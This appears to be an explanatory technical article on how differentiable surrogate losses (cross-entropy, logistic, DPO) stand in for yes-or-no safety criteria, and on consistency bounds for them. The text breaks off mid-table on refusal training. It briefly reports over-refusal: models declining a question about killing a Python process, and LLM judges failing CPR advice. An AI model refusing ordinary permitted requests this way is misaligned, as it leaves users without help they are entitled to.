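# Differentiable stand-ins for discrete safety criteria in AI training, and where they diverge

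## What is a differentiable stand-in, and why does training need one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers want it to meet safety criteria, many of which are yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the model refused a request it should have refused, whether a message counts as harmful, or whether an answer obeyed a written rule. Nearly all neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which can't use a yes-or-no verdict directly because it requires a quantity that changes a little whenever the network changes a little. Developers therefore train on another quantity, one that changes smoothly or that another network has learned to compute, and rely on it to change with the verdict.

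The criterion is the yes-or-no condition that the model should meet, and a stand-in is the quantity that training optimises in its place. A stand-in that is a differentiable loss function (a formula with a calculable slope, whose value training is meant to reduce) is called a surrogate loss. A gap is any difference between what the stand-in indicates and whether the model meets the criterion. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the whole alignment problem as a gap of this sort, between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. The true objective there can be as broad as driving safely and comfortably, but gaps also occur with much narrower objectives, such as correct refusal.

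### Three yes-or-no criteria

A model refuses correctly when it turns down the requests its developer wants turned down and answers the rest. Refusing a request that deserved an answer is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety-training examples affects refusals, includes a safety-tuned model that says it can't help with "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about closing a stuck program. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat declined the same question about Linux, saying that it is unethical to harm processes. Models also answer requests they should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered the version that read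 like a technical calculation and refused the blunter one. The paper attributes this to training that treats each prompt as a binary decision to comply or refuse.

A harmful-content classifier is a separate model that reads a text and decides whether to flag it. For example, a filter on a chat service should flag a threat but not "this heat is killing me". The classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "harmful". Each classifier in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) has two thresholds. One gives the best balance between catching harmful items and passing harmless ones. The other is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. The same network with the same scores can therefore give different verdicts, depending on the threshold.

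Compliance with a written rule is the most open-ended of the three. OpenAI's published Model Spec contains a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults. Anthropic has "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours. It values such rules because they make a model's actions more predictable and testable, but acknowledges that they can fit unforeseen situations badly. Most rules cover less serious matters. For example, OpenAI asks its models to typically keep a refusal to one sentence and never preach. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models as judges, which returned true or false for whether each response complied with each such statement. In one example, every judge passed the short refusal from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and failed the refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

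### Why gradient descent gets nothing from a verdict

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Gradient descent computes, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$. The method then moves all the parameters a short way downhill and starts again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the step for safety training in its standard form,

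$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses the average slope over a small batch of training examples, a variant that the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) counts among the most effective ways to train a classifier.

The loss that matches a yes-or-no criterion is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one. Its average over a set of cases is the error rate. Suppose a model should refuse some request, it refuses whenever its probability of refusing exceeds 0.5, and this probability is 0.30. A small change to the parameters raises it to 0.31. The loss is 1 both before and after, so the slope is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the parameters. The same holds at 0.45. At 0.5 the loss jumps from 1 to 0, so it has no slope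 there.

Every case in the training set behaves like this, so the total 0-1 loss is piecewise constant as a function of the network's weights, as *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) describes it. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent stays stuck at its starting point, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) puts it. Methods that don't use gradients still face a hard problem. According to another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), finding the rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard even for linear rules. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size. Sun and colleagues point out that the measures developers care about, besides having no usable gradient, often take too much computation to evaluate at every training step.

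### Losses that take the verdict's place

The oldest remedy for language models is to show the model a good response and make that response more probable. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$; the model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over responses, is the policy. The cross-entropy loss on a target text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

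$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before the $t$-th. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) The sum equals minus the log-probability of the whole text, and it falls to zero as the model becomes certain of every token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this fine-tuning on example responses uses the same loss as the original training on raw text, except that the tokens of the prompt do not count towards it.

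For refusals, the target might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The loss then measures the probability of that wording, so a differently worded refusal gets no credit even though it meets the criterion equally well. The loss also spreads its effect over all the tokens, when perhaps only the first few determine whether the response is a refusal. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports, from a token-level analysis, that fine-tuning on supplied text spreads the gradient across the full response and gives only coarse guidance on the decisions that matter for safety.

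Where the data carry a yes/no label, as for a classifier, the usual choice is the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. The network outputs an unbounded number $z$. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability, $p = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and with a label $y$ of 1 or 0 the loss is

$$L_{\log} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

For any example, one of the two terms is zero. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that this loss decreases smoothly as a prediction gets closer to being correct, instead of changing only at the decision boundary as a verdict does. For the earlier request, where the right decision has probability 0.30, the logistic loss is 1.204, and at 0.31 it is 1.171. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, here $-0.70$, so gradient descent has a direction and a fairly steep slope to follow. The slope stays nonzero after the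 decision is right. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the verdict.

Often nobody can write the ideal response or say whether a given one is good enough, but people can say which of two is better. Such a preference pair consists of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, supposes that each response has a score $r$ and that a judge prefers the first of two with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Fitting the scores to the recorded choices gives the pairwise logistic loss,

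$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This is the logistic loss again, with $z$ replaced by the margin, the difference between the two scores. Developers use it to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then use those scores to guide the language model's training. The logistic loss stands in for a 0-1 loss on rankings, which counts 1 for each pair in the wrong order. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that for neural networks, a surrogate loss close to its best attainable value does not by itself guarantee a low ranking error.

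The formula uses only the margin between the two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. This matters for safety because no point on the scale marks where a response becomes acceptable. Given two harmful responses, a reward model fully satisfies the loss by scoring the less harmful one higher.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, let the language model supply the scores: the score of a response is the logarithm of how much more probable it has become than it was under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Scaled by a positive constant $\beta$, the score is

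$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the loss is the pairwise logistic loss on these scores:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The two models start out identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers the rejected response's by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

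### Rewarding the verdict itself

Reinforcement learning takes another route, and at first sight it makes the stand-ins above unnecessary. The model writes its own responses, something assigns each a reward $R(x,y)$, and training raises the expected reward. The gradient of that expectation is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

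The proof takes two lines. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which turns the sum back into an expectation. An expectation is something one can estimate by sampling: draw some responses, grade them, and push up the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. $R$ enters as a plain number and nobody ever differentiates it, so a verdict of 0 or 1 will do. (Rafailov and colleagues describe the objective as non-differentiable because language is discrete. That is a little loose. One cannot differentiate through the act of picking a token, but the expected reward does have a gradient, and this formula is it.)

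The flatness of the 0-1 loss can still be a problem. If every response the model samples for a prompt is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and so is the estimated gradient. Lambert notes that rewards of only 0 or 1 also make the estimates noisier. Practitioners have long responded by designing rewards with more gradations. In an observation study, Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) found that experts who design such rewards by hand tend to misspecify the task.

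The larger difficulty is that something has to compute a verdict on every sampled response throughout training. In mathematics, a program can do this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker, where the check used in training coincides with the desired outcome. No such checker exists for "should have refused", so the grader, meaning the model or program that gives the verdict, is either a reward model trained on human judgements or a language model that is shown the rule. This grader becomes the stand-in. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues used a grader that scores the safety of a response from 0 to 1, with middle values for borderline and minor violations, whereas their tests classed each response as either safe or unsafe.

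Graders make some mistakes that a smoother score would not fix. Under one of OpenAI's rules on imminent danger, the model should disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that their judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which the emergency called for. They blame both the rule's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. Training on those verdicts would have made the models worse at helping people in imminent danger, which was the rule's purpose.

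A reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those it learned from, so developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. Lambert adds that many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out.

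DPO comes from this same penalised objective. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too long to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and putting the rest into the pairwise logistic loss yields the DPO loss. DPO thereby avoids sampling and grading during training. In exchange it learns from a fixed set of responses, which may not resemble what the model will write afterwards.

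### A lower loss with more errors

Smooth losses are useful because they usually fall as errors fall, but they don't always. Suppose two models are given the same ten prompts. Each prompt has one right decision (refuse or answer), and a model makes whichever decision it assigns more than half the probability.

| | Probability of the right decision | Mean log loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55 on all ten | 0.598 | 0 |
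| Model B | 0.99 on nine, 0.2 on one | 0.170 | 1 |

Model A's loss is $-\log 0.55 = 0.598$ on every prompt. Model B's loss is 0.010 on each of nine prompts and 1.609 on the tenth, for a total of 1.700 and an average of 0.170. B's average loss is less than a third of A's, so a developer who picks the model with the lower loss picks B, which makes the only error in the table. That is a bad choice if the tenth prompt is the one dangerous request among the ten.

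The loss ranks the two models correctly if they sample their responses, as language models often do, instead of always taking the likeliest. Model A would then make 4.5 errors in ten on average, and model B about 0.9, though B would still fail on the tenth prompt four times out of five. Which model makes fewer errors, and by how much, therefore depends on how the models turn probabilities into behaviour, which the loss doesn't measure. Continued training would also act on B's error. The slope is $-0.8$ on the tenth prompt and $-0.01$ on each of the other nine, so nearly all of the next update goes towards fixing the tenth. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the network can fix that prompt without making others worse.

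Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same pattern in a self-driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, people drift slightly left or right, and a model lowers its loss a little on every stretch by matching that drift better. Rare hazards contribute little to the average loss. A model that is slightly better on wide roads but gives a 50% probability to hitting a rare obstacle can therefore have a lower imitation loss than a far safer model.

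### Five sources of a gap

The ways in which a stand-in and its criterion come apart go back to five sources, which can act together.

1. Smoothing: the stand-in has a slope where the criterion has a step, so it can improve without changing any verdict, and a verdict can flip on a tiny change in the stand-in.
2. Averaging: training lowers a mean over many cases, so small gains on common ones can outweigh a failure on a rare and serious one.
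3. Given text: the loss scores responses that somebody supplied, while the criterion applies to the responses that the model writes itself.
4. A wrong grader or label: the verdict that training relies on is itself mistaken, as with the CPR instructions.
5. Changed data: a stand-in that agrees with the criterion on one set of prompts and responses parts from it on another, either because optimisation has pushed the model towards new kinds of response or because users send new kinds of prompt.

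The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a different division. It starts from Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories, which sort mismatches between a proxy and its target by the mechanism that exposes them: selection, extrapolation, intervention or an adversary. The survey treats these as candidate explanations and warns that a symptom alone does not identify the category. Nor does a symptom alone identify which of the five sources is responsible. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a Python process may have learned this from a wrong label, from supplied refusals triggered by the word "kill", or from training data that included no programmers, and the refusal reads the same in each case.

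## When does a low surrogate loss guarantee few errors?

Of the two models compared earlier, the one with the lower loss made the only error, though a low enough loss would have ruled that error out. Statisticians proved in the early 2000s that, for most common losses, a classifier with close to the lowest possible loss also has close to the lowest possible error rate. Their proofs assume that the classifier can be any function. Neural networks can compute only some functions, which weakens the guarantee, and a 2026 theorem seems to remove it altogether for preference pairs.

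### Calibrated losses

Some errors are unavoidable because annotators disagree about labels. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an annotator calls a given message harmful. If $\eta = 0.7$, a classifier that flags the message disagrees with the label 30% of the time, and one that passes it disagrees 70% of the time, so flagging is the better decision. The Bayes error is the error rate of a classifier that makes the better decision on every message. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the Bayes error, and its excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest average that any function could reach.

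Write the labels as $+1$ (harmful) and $-1$ (harmless), and let $\varphi(v)$ be the loss when the score times the label equals $v$. The logistic loss is then $\varphi(v) = \log(1+e^{-v})$, and giving the message a score of $z$ costs, on average,

$$C_\eta(z) = \eta\,\varphi(z) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-z).$$

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than ½, the lowest value of $C_\eta$ among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than its lowest value overall. The logistic loss meets this condition. At $\eta = 0.7$, the best score is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, with an average loss of 0.611. Among scores that are zero or negative, zero has the lowest average loss, 0.693, so a wrong decision on this message raises the average loss by at least 0.082 above the minimum.

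A convex loss (one whose curve never bends downwards) is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails this test, $e^{-2v}$ for $v \le 0$ and $e^{-v}$ for $v > 0$, which falls steadily but has a kink at zero. For a message with $\eta = 0.4$, its average is lowest at a score of exactly zero, so even perfect training leaves the decision to whatever rule breaks ties.

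A loss is Bayes-consistent if, whatever the data, driving the excess loss to zero also drives the excess error to zero. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to calibration. It doesn't tell a developer how low the loss has to go, and for that one needs a rate. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, derived one for the logistic loss:

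$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}.$$

A wrong decision on a message adds $|2\eta - 1|$ to the expected error, and Zhang shows that it adds at least $(2\eta-1)^2/2$ to the expected loss. Averaging over messages gives the formula, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows an excess error of up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The bound is tight. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on every message and a classifier scores each one barely on the wrong side of zero. Its excess loss is 0.0201, and it disagrees with 60% of the labels, while the best classifier would disagree with 40%. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.02, a tenth as much, the excess loss must fall to 0.0002, a hundredth as much.

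The square root comes from the curvature of the logistic loss around zero. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-v)$, is straight there, and Zhang's constants for it bound the excess error by the excess loss. But its kink at $v=1$ slows down gradient methods. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) join a straight section around zero to a smooth tail and prove that the resulting loss keeps the hinge loss's better rate without a kink. On a standard set of small photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, their loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6%. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for cleaner labels, where few items have an $\eta$ near ½. Safety labels are unlikely to be that clean on borderline requests, where annotators disagree most.

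### What the classical bound assumes

A developer can't determine excess loss from a training curve alone, because the curve doesn't show the lowest achievable loss. An average loss of 0.63 could be 0.02 above a minimum of 0.61, if the annotators disagree a great deal, or 0.6 above a minimum of 0.03.

A cruder bound avoids the problem. Every wrong decision has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. For the two models compared earlier, the bound is 24.5% for model B, which made 10% errors, and 86% for model A, which made none. The bound is useful only when the loss is very low, and noisy labels prevent that. If annotators split 70 to 30 on everything, the loss can't go below 0.611, which keeps the bound at 88% or higher.

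Zhang, like Bartlett and colleagues, compares a classifier with the best function of any kind. Zhang also bounds the error when the model class doesn't contain that function. If the best model in the class has an excess loss of $\varepsilon_1$, and training ends with a loss $\varepsilon_2$ above that model's, the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)}$. More training reduces $\varepsilon_2$ but not $\varepsilon_1$, and nobody knows how large $\varepsilon_1$ is for a real network.

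The loss and the error must also be averaged over all the same data, not just the training examples. A filter with a low loss on forum posts may still make many errors on chat messages. Even a low error rate doesn't rule out rare, serious failures. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a model that mishandles every dangerous request and nothing else has an error rate of 0.1%, which would satisfy almost any bound of this kind.

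### Bounds for the models one can actually train

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of functions that a given kind of network can compute within its limits on size and weights. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound compares a model $h$ with the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ instead of the best function imaginable. Writing $R$ for the error rate, $L$ for the average surrogate loss and a star for the lowest value within $\mathcal{H}$, it has the form

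$$R(h) - R^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M_R \;\le\; \Gamma\big(L(h) - L^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M_L\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a function that never decreases. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) explains the practical advantage: the bound applies to a model that only comes within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss, and all real training stops short of the minimum. For the usual smooth losses, $\Gamma$ still behaves like a square root near zero. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), combines such bounds with a measure of how easily the model class fits random noise, which turns them into guarantees for a finite training set that hold with a chosen probability.

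$M_R$ and $M_L$ are minimizability gaps. Each is the difference between what the best single model in the class achieves on average and what could be achieved by picking the best model separately for every item. Suppose every model in a class must give the same score to two equally common messages, one harmful and one harmless. The lowest average loss is then 0.693, from scoring both zero. Separate models could bring the loss on each message arbitrarily close to zero, so $M_L$ is 0.693. According to *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), the gaps vanish when, for instance, some model in the class fits the data perfectly. When $M_L$ isn't zero, it remains in the bound however long training continues.

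### A pair that no model can separate

*Mind the Gap* applies this framework to preference pairs. The score of a response is $h(x,y)$, and the error rate is the share of pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. The surrogate loss on a pair is $\Phi(u)$, where $u$ is the better response's score minus the worse one's. For DPO, $\Phi(u) = \log(1+e^{-\beta u})$, so $u$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$.

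Mohri and Zhong make three assumptions about the class of models. It is regular, meaning that for any pair and either order, some model in the class ranks the pair in that order. It is also equicontinuous, in their sense of the word, meaning that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores no model in the class can separate by $\epsilon$ or more. Near-synonymous responses are the intended example. Finally, the class contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0. Under these assumptions, their Theorem 4.3 shows that any $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound valid for all data distributions has $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for every $t$. Such a bound gives no information, because an error rate is never above 1.

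The proof builds one bad case:

1. Put all the data on a single pair, always labelled the same way. By regularity some model ranks it correctly, so the lowest error in the class is 0. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are 0 as well.
2. Consider the zero function. It produces a tie, and the paper's convention resolves ties in favour of the response listed first. List the worse response first, and the zero function has an error rate of 1.
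3. By equicontinuity, choose the pair so that no model separates it by $\epsilon$. The lowest loss any model can reach is then at least $\Phi(\epsilon)$. The zero function's loss is $\Phi(0)$, so its excess loss is at most $\Phi(0) - \Phi(\epsilon)$.
4. Put these values into the bound, which now requires $1 \le \Gamma\big(\Phi(0) - \Phi(\epsilon)\big)$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the quantity in brackets goes to 0, so $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$. Since $\Gamma$ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

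With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the zero function's loss is at most 0.0005 above the lowest attainable loss, but the function gets every example wrong.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, had earlier proved the same kind of failure for linear models and small networks with bounded weights, whose scores can't differ much on inputs that lie close together. They restored a meaningful bound by letting the ranker decline to rank close pairs, with a fixed penalty for each. This barely improved the measured results. In their image-ranking test, the average penalty was 8.33% without abstention and 8.25% with the best abstention setting. Settings that set aside more pairs, with a higher penalty for each, pushed the average above 20%.

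### Adding a margin

A bound does exist if the scores never come close together. Suppose that every model in the class separates every pair by at least $\gamma$, and that for each pair some models separate it by exactly $\gamma$ in either direction. A correct ranking can then have a loss as low as $\Phi(\gamma)$ or lower, while a wrong one costs at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$. For the DPO loss the difference between these works out to exactly $\beta\gamma$, and Mohri and Zhong obtain, leaving out the minimizability gaps,

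$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess loss}}{\beta\gamma}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and an excess loss of 0.05, a margin of 20 limits the excess error to 2.5%, and a margin of 1 limits it to 50%. A margin of 0.1 gives 500%, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A margin of 20 is a strong requirement because, for every pair, training must have changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 485 million relative to the reference model.

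Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that ordinary networks can't satisfy the theorem's condition. If a network's scores change continuously with its input, and it scores one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for others, then the two scores are equal somewhere in between, which the condition rules out. The theorem therefore covers only models that always rank the two responses in the same order, or whose scores jump when the order changes.

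Their practical proposal is to move the margin from the model into the loss. The margin-shifted loss is $\Phi(u - \gamma)$, so a pair ranked correctly by exactly $\gamma$ has the same loss as a tie under the ordinary loss. Since a misranked pair has a shifted loss of at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, the error rate is at most the average shifted loss divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$. Stating the bound in terms of excess loss adds a term called the margin approximation gap. This gap is the lowest attainable shifted loss divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$, minus the lowest attainable error rate, with both minimums taken pair by pair and then averaged.

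This term can be large. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, $\Phi(-\gamma)$ is 2.127. If the model can separate responses by at most 1, its shifted loss can't fall below 1.313, and the bound stays above 61% even if the model ranks every pair correctly. If it can separate them by 10, the bound can fall to about 0.02%. Losses that rise more steeply for badly ranked pairs can bring the bound lower. A cubed version of the hinge loss lowers the 61% minimum to about 30%.

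The paper describes a margin as necessary for consistency, which is a stronger claim than it proves. The proof for the shifted loss also works with $\gamma = 0$. In the single-pair example, where no model can separate the responses, the approximation gap is close to 1, so the new bound is as uninformative as the old one.

Margins can also grow too large. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, points out that the penalised objective behind DPO has its optimum at a finite margin, the difference in reward divided by $\beta$, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The two conflict when each pair has a single fixed label. If each pair appeared many times in the data, with the labels split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the loss would be lowest at that finite margin. Preference datasets usually label each pair only once, so minimising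 the DPO loss keeps increasing the margin past the optimum.

### Tests of the structure-aware variant

A fixed margin makes little sense for two responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which sets each pair's margin in proportion to the distance between its responses. In their main experiments, they used another network to embed each response as a vector that represents its meaning, and computed the distance from the angle between the two vectors. They compared SA-DPO with standard DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference model. They tuned SimPO's margin on separate data and matched SA-DPO's average margin to it, so SA-DPO's better results were not simply due to larger margins.

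The table shows the share of test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. The UltraFeedback rows are for Llama 3 8B and the DPO-Mix-7k rows are for Qwen2.5 7B. A pair is "distinct" if its two responses are further apart than the median.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
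| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

Most of the gains are one to three percentage points, but SA-DPO beat DPO by 11 points on the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs. That fits the theory, since those are the pairs whose scores are hardest to separate.

The paper's headline figure is a 58.5% win rate against standard DPO in head-to-head comparisons of generated answers. SimPO was not included in this comparison, which used 200 conversational prompts and one automatic judge, PairRM, a network trained to compare responses. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 65%. None of the experiments measured refusals or harmful content.

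A smaller test on 100 artificial pairs of near-identical responses is harder to interpret. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's reached 0.003, which Mohri and Zhong attribute to the difficulty of forcing a distinction between synonyms under DPO. But the final margins they report were about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the synonyms more, even though it was designed to avoid separating them.

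The choice of distance matters for safety training. "You can take these together" and "You can't take these together" are almost the same text, and a measure that puts them close together would require only a small margin between them, even though their order is vital. The paper mentions that the margin could instead be set from the difference in a trusted reward model's scores, which would avoid this problem if the reward model scores such pairs correctly.

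### How far the negative result reaches

Theorem 4.3 concerns excess loss, not the loss itself. In the single-pair example, the zero function has a loss of 0.693, and no other model in the class can do noticeably better. DPO training starts at that same loss, so anyone who saw it would know that training had not succeeded. The abstract's claim that ranking error can stay high while the surrogate loss goes to zero is true only of the excess loss. If the DPO loss is 0.05 on fresh pairs, the crude bound guarantees that the model misranks at most 7.2% of them.

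The theorem doesn't depend on the tie-breaking convention, even though the zero function gets the pair wrong only because the convention counts a tie as an error. (In the classical setting, Zhang and Bartlett et al. both remark that the treatment of a zero score doesn't matter.) Without the convention, the proof can use a model that ranks the pair strictly the wrong way. Regularity guarantees that the class contains such a model, and equicontinuity guarantees that it misranks the pair by less than $\epsilon$. Its excess loss is then also close to zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

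Equicontinuity is a more serious weakness because text is discrete. Mohri and Zhong chose an unusually weak version, which requires only a few inseparable pairs, and they argue that language models satisfy it because the models are continuous. But if prompts and responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs. Regularity means that for each pair, some model separates it by a positive amount, and the smallest of finitely many positive amounts is still positive. Below that amount the condition fails, so the theorem strictly requires infinitely many pairs. Even with finitely many, though, the smallest amount could be so tiny that the resulting guarantee is worthless.

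The paper's Theorem 5.5 gives a positive result for finite data. It assumes a finite set of pairs with fixed, non-contradictory labels, a model that can rank all of them correctly, and freedom to multiply the model's raw outputs by any positive number. Under these assumptions, driving the DPO loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero. Each misranked pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so with 10,000 equally weighted pairs, an average loss below 0.0000693 means that none are misranked. Equicontinuity forbids the freedom to multiply outputs, since that would allow any difference between them to grow without limit. The two theorems therefore describe different classes of model. A language model whose weights have changed only slightly in a short fine-tuning run probably resembles the equicontinuous class more. Theorem 5.5 also covers only the pairs in the set, and real preference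 data contain contradictory labels.

The negative result is also a worst case over all possible data. It rules out a formula that converts excess loss into ranking error for every dataset, but it doesn't determine how many pairs a particular model misranks. A developer can measure that by counting the model's errors on labelled pairs it hasn't trained on, which requires no assumption about margins or continuity. In the table above, even the best method misranked about a fifth of the distinct pairs after training. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing a loss than for certifying a model. A model that ranks a pair correctly also may not write the better response, which is a separate problem with preference training.

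All of these guarantees, including the classical ones, concern agreement with the labels. Suppose the labels differ from the criterion on 5% of cases and a classifier differs from the labels on 2.5%. The classifier may then differ from the criterion on 2.5% to 7.5% of cases, depending on how the two sets of errors overlap, and no surrogate loss can narrow that range. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of request, as the automatic judges did with CPR instructions, a lower loss makes the model repeat that mistake more consistently.

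## Does training on written refusals teach a model to refuse correctly?

Supervised refusal training doesn't guarantee correct refusals, even if the labels are correct. Developers pair harmful prompts with written refusals and train the model to lower the cross-entropy loss on those texts. This loss doesn't reward refusals that are worded differently. It also covers only prompts that call for a refusal, so a model that refused every prompt would do as well on it as one that refused correctly.

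Developers therefore mix in harmless prompts with ordinary answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined objective as

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, y_{\text{refusal}}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, y_{\text{answer}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on one text and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusals.

### How the opening tokens settle the outcome

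Suppose a user asks how to break into a house, and the training text is "I cannot help with that". The probabilities below are invented, but they follow a typical pattern in which the model assigns low probability to the start of the refusal and high probability to the rest.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
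| cannot | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| that | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Total | | 5.273 | | 0.770 |

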